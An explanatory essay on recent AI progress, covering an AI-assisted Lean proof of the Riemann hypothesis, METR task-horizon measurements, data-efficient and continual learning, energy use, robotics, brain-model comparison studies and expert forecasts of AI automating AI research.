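In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which would mean that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had made partial progress on this function but couldn't settle the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had produced with Claude.

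According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps that he could not yet explain as an expert. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted two more results from the same day. With heavy use of AI, Alpöge and his colleagues had proved that the two standard sets of equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when no outside force acts on the fluid.

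Many people suspect that language models only recombine what people have written. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* gives some evidence on both sides. In October, an OpenAI model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians who analysed the proof found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to combine. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford thought at first glance that the November proof of the full hypothesis worked completely differently. Even if that proof also recombines known ideas, human mathematicians had failed to find one for 167 years.

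A person may also have come close to a proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians are still working through.

These results relied on more than neural networks. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Lean's checker accepts a line only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so a model can propose thousands of arguments, most of them flawed, and keep the few that pass. Lean does not check whether the statement at the top of the file is the one mathematicians meant to prove. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved the version of the hypothesis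 in Lean's shared library, which experts had already vetted. They then ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, and all accepted it.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus credits much of the recent progress in AI to symbolic tools of this kind, such as code interpreters and verification, rather than to larger networks. He wrote in May 2026, before the largest results in mathematics, which partly support his view. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that the proof checker Lean played a major role in both of the projects on fluid equations that became public in September. However, Lean has existed since 2013 and did not find proofs of famous conjectures by itself. The network supplied the ideas, and Lean checked them so that people could rely on them. Neither part closely copies anything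 in the brain, and a human mathematician would also need a checker to be certain of a proof this long.

### Long tasks and uncertain answers

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a machine can check the answers. To compare models with people on a wider range of work, the research organisation METR estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that this figure rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the second estimate is very rough, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds harder tasks and estimates that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon doubles about every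 3.6 months.

These tasks are mostly software problems with clear answers. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on METR's own list of ways the original tasks differed from real work. A computer could score all of them, none involved other agents, and few penalized a single mistake or required careful use of a limited resource. Marcus adds that succeeding half the time is a low standard for anything that must be reliable.

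OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how its agents performed on real work inside the company. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. On METR's test tasks, models succeed half the time at tasks that take a person about a day, while OpenAI's agents hadn't quite reached that rate on tasks of two to four hours. The gap can't be measured exactly because the two sets of tasks and models differ. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is also growing, because performance on real tasks has improved more slowly than forecasts based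 on METR's chart predicted.

People outperform models by more when a task calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In an earlier experiment, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two gained about 1% and 1.5%, while human volunteers had needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1%. These two models were better value than people on small budgets, but people became better value once budgets passed a threshold of at most about $3,300.

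This pattern probably comes from how the models learn. Developers improve them by reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each attempt, and a computer can score a program or a proof much more easily than a research plan. Epoch AI, a research group, gave this explanation for its finding that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics. The explanation doesn't depend on the models lacking some feature of nerve cells. But people develop judgment from a few experiences whose results may take years to arrive, so the models' lag may also reflect how much more people learn from each example.

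### Learning from fewer words

The gap between training data and a person's experience is even wider for models larger than Phi-3-mini. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times the 100 million words or fewer that a child hears by age 13. This gap is probably the best-known argument that the brain has a better learning method.

The BabyLM Challenge tests the argument directly by having researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, much of it speech and simple text of the kind children meet. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues reported that the best entry, an improved transformer, scored higher on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. The tests mostly cover grammar and basic understanding. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by training on easy text before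 harder text, but this mostly failed. In the 2024 round, teams that used more computing generally did better, and no entry trained on pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baselines.

Ordinary engineering can also reduce the amount of text a model needs. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues limited models to 200 million tokens, roughly what a young adult has heard and read, but didn't limit computation. They repeated the text many times, discouraged large weights much more strongly than usual and averaged the predictions of several networks. Together, these changes matched the standard method with about five times as much text. That is still far from closing a 100,000-fold gap, though nobody has shown that a brain-like method would close it either.

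The comparison also leaves out what children see. The computer scientist Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes per second through the eyes. This comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, slightly more than the text used to train a large language model, so by this measure children are no more data-efficient than the models. But most of those bytes add little because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and children born blind also learn to speak.

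Any head start that evolution gave children can't have been a large store of facts. Zador argued in 2019 that the genome is far too small to specify the brain's connections. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, while the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. The genome must therefore encode fairly compact rules for wiring and learning. This is a good reason to think a better learning rule exists, but it doesn't show that neuroscience is the only way to find it.

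A trained model can learn some things quickly. Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. A human student would presumably use both the explanations of grammar and the example sentences, but Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit models got from such a book came from the example sentences.

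### Learning after training

Gemini's knowledge of Kalamang disappeared when the session ended, because the book was only in its context, the text it can consult while answering, and its weights never changed. A person who studied Kalamang for a month would still know some of it the next year. Developers work around this by letting agents keep notes and search them later, and by releasing new models every few months. Notes are a poor substitute for practice, since reading notes about playing the violin isn't enough to be able to play it.

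A language model could learn from each conversation by updating its weights afterward, but new learning tends to overwrite old. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts by ordinary training, and its score on general questions it used to answer well fell by 89%. They then gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only those it used much more for the new facts than for other text. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the general questions fell by only 11%.

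This remedy comes from engineering, and its method for choosing the slots resembles one that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document. Other remedies borrow more from the brain. One is the replay of old memories. Another is Hope, a design proposed by researchers at Google in 2025, in which different parts of a network update at different rates. They compared this with the brain's rhythms, and versions with around a billion weights did slightly better than ordinary transformers. No remedy of either kind has yet produced a model that learns on the job for months as an employee does.

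### Energy and physical skill

The brain's energy advantage over AI depends on whether the energy used to train a model is divided among its users. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million chip-hours on chips that draw up to 700 watts, or about 21.6 gigawatt-hours at full power. A brain running on 12 watts uses 2.1 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, about a ten-thousandth as much. But a company can train a model once and then copy it. If a million people use the model, each one's share of the training energy is about 22 kilowatt-hours, about a hundredth of what one brain uses in those 20 years.

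Using a model takes less energy than the comparison with supercomputers suggests. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, as much energy as a 12-watt brain uses in 72 seconds. Many requests would take a person longer than that to answer. Google also said that better software, models and digital chips had reduced the figure 33-fold in a year. Agents that work for hours use far more energy. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices. Analog and neuromorphic chips might reduce energy use further, but digital efficiency is still improving quickly. High energy use has not stopped companies from building capable systems.

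Physical skill is harder to assess because robots have no equivalent of the internet to learn from. Written text doesn't record how hard a hand presses on an egg. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, programs controlled a simulated two-armed robot through 50 household tasks, and the winner earned 26% of the available score. Robots have probably improved since then, but most people already find tasks like tidying a room easy. The winner was built on a transformer already trained on language and images, so transformers are also among the leading designs in robotics.

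A more brain-like design seems most likely to help in robotics. Animals control their bodies with little energy, short delays and signals that arrive as separate events, conditions that suit neuromorphic chips. But there are known alternatives, including more recordings of robots, better simulators and cheaper sensors.

### Whether language models resemble the brain inside

Perhaps these systems work because training has made them more like the brain than their design suggests. Neuroscientists have tested this by trying to predict brain activity from language models. Volunteers read or listen to language while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity. The researchers give a model the same words and record the activity of its units. Using most of the text, they fit a weighted sum of the units' activity to each brain recording, then test whether it predicts the brain's response to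 the rest.

No model can predict random noise, so researchers compare a model's result with a noise ceiling, an estimate of how well a perfect model could do. Suppose 40% of the variation in a recording is a consistent response to the words and the rest is noise. A model that predicts 30% of the variation has captured three-quarters of what a perfect model could.

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 models this way. The best transformers predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in some data sets, and models that guessed the next word better also predicted brain activity better. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction also shapes the brain's language areas. In 2023, Richard Antonello and colleagues found that the predictions of brain activity kept improving as models grew from 125 million to 30 billion weights,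 with a total gain of about 15%.

Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues objected in 2024 that much of the match between language models and brain recordings has a trivial cause. Brain recordings change slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences are similar. If researchers pick the test sentences at random, most of them are next to sentences used for fitting. In the data sets Feghhi's team examined, a feature based only on the sentences' closeness to each other predicted brain responses better than the language models did. When the team tested on whole passages that had not been used for fitting, most of GPT-2's remaining success on one widely used data set came from sentence length, position in the passage and the meanings of individual words. Only a small part depended on context, which transformers are supposed to handle well.

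There is a similar problem with the evidence that people and language models both predict upcoming words. In 2022, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain activity from nine epilepsy patients listening to a podcast and found signs of the next word before it was spoken, which they concluded was prediction. But words in a story are related to the ones before them, and in 2025 Inés Schönmann and colleagues showed that the same signs appear in the sound of the speech itself, which can't predict anything.

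The match between models and brains is therefore real, but it can come from the statistics of language rather than a shared method. To show a shared computation, researchers would have to interfere with both systems and find that they fail in the same way. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues also found in 2025 that a model's resemblance to the brain's language areas mostly develops early in training, while the model is learning grammar, and grows little as it gains knowledge and reasoning ability. Vision networks showed the same pattern, so models don't seem to need to become more brain-like to become more capable.

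### What researchers expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran a survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, most of whom were academics, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence.

The survey asked about scaling, not about whether AI needs a fundamentally new design, though people often cite this result as evidence that it does. Someone could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect small improvements to transformers to be enough. Marcus doubts that scaling is enough and wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which would make AI less like a network of nerve cells. The survey also did not ask whether what is missing would come from the brain.

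Some of the answers have also held up better than others. Progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, agents that work in teams and tools like Lean, as well as from larger models, so the sceptics may have been right that scaling alone would not be enough. They were probably too pessimistic if they meant that the whole family of methods was close to its limit. Specific forecasts are easier to check. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of several hundred experts about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The typical expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040, and this happened in September 2026.

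More recent forecasts respond to evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's 11-week investigation at the company found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). The computing power used for training had not grown any faster, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports these conclusions.

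The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that general AI was not close, mainly because language models can't keep learning on the job. Early in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The results in mathematics were a major reason. Models still don't learn continuously in the way he had thought necessary, so he evidently came to think that they could get much further without continuous learning, or that AI would help solve the problem.

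Others expect it even sooner. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that some people treat a possibility as the baseline. Neither forecast depends on AI copying the brain more closely. Mother Jones adds that these forecasters belong to a small circle and that many of their premises remain hotly contested.

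The researcher Ege Erdil forecast a longer timeline in a debate that Patel published on November 27. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. The later date leaves more time for a new design to appear, but it doesn't imply that one is necessary, since shortages of data, chips or real-world experience could also slow progress.

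In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued that language models will level off before they reach general intelligence, and that the system that reaches it will use learning methods similar to those of the human cortex. He thinks these methods are fairly simple, though nobody has fully worked them out. His main evidence is that people can master a new field, and even invent one, without a large supply of examples to imitate. LeCun agrees that language models are not enough, but he would instead train networks on video to predict what happens in the physical world.

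The proof of the Riemann hypothesis challenges Byrnes's view, because a language model did work that no person could have taught it by example. He could reply that the model had Lean to check its work, and that most new fields have no such checker. METR's judgment tasks fit that reply. His view would look much weaker if models began to do well at research whose results take months to assess, and stronger if they kept failing at such research while their mathematics scores rose.

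Byrnes expects the cortex's learning methods to run as ordinary programs on digital chips, possibly with much less computing than today's models use. He does not think that AI needs analog parts or a simulation of individual neurons. If AI research continues to speed up, current models might also help find those methods by analyzing brain data or deriving better learning rules from mathematics.
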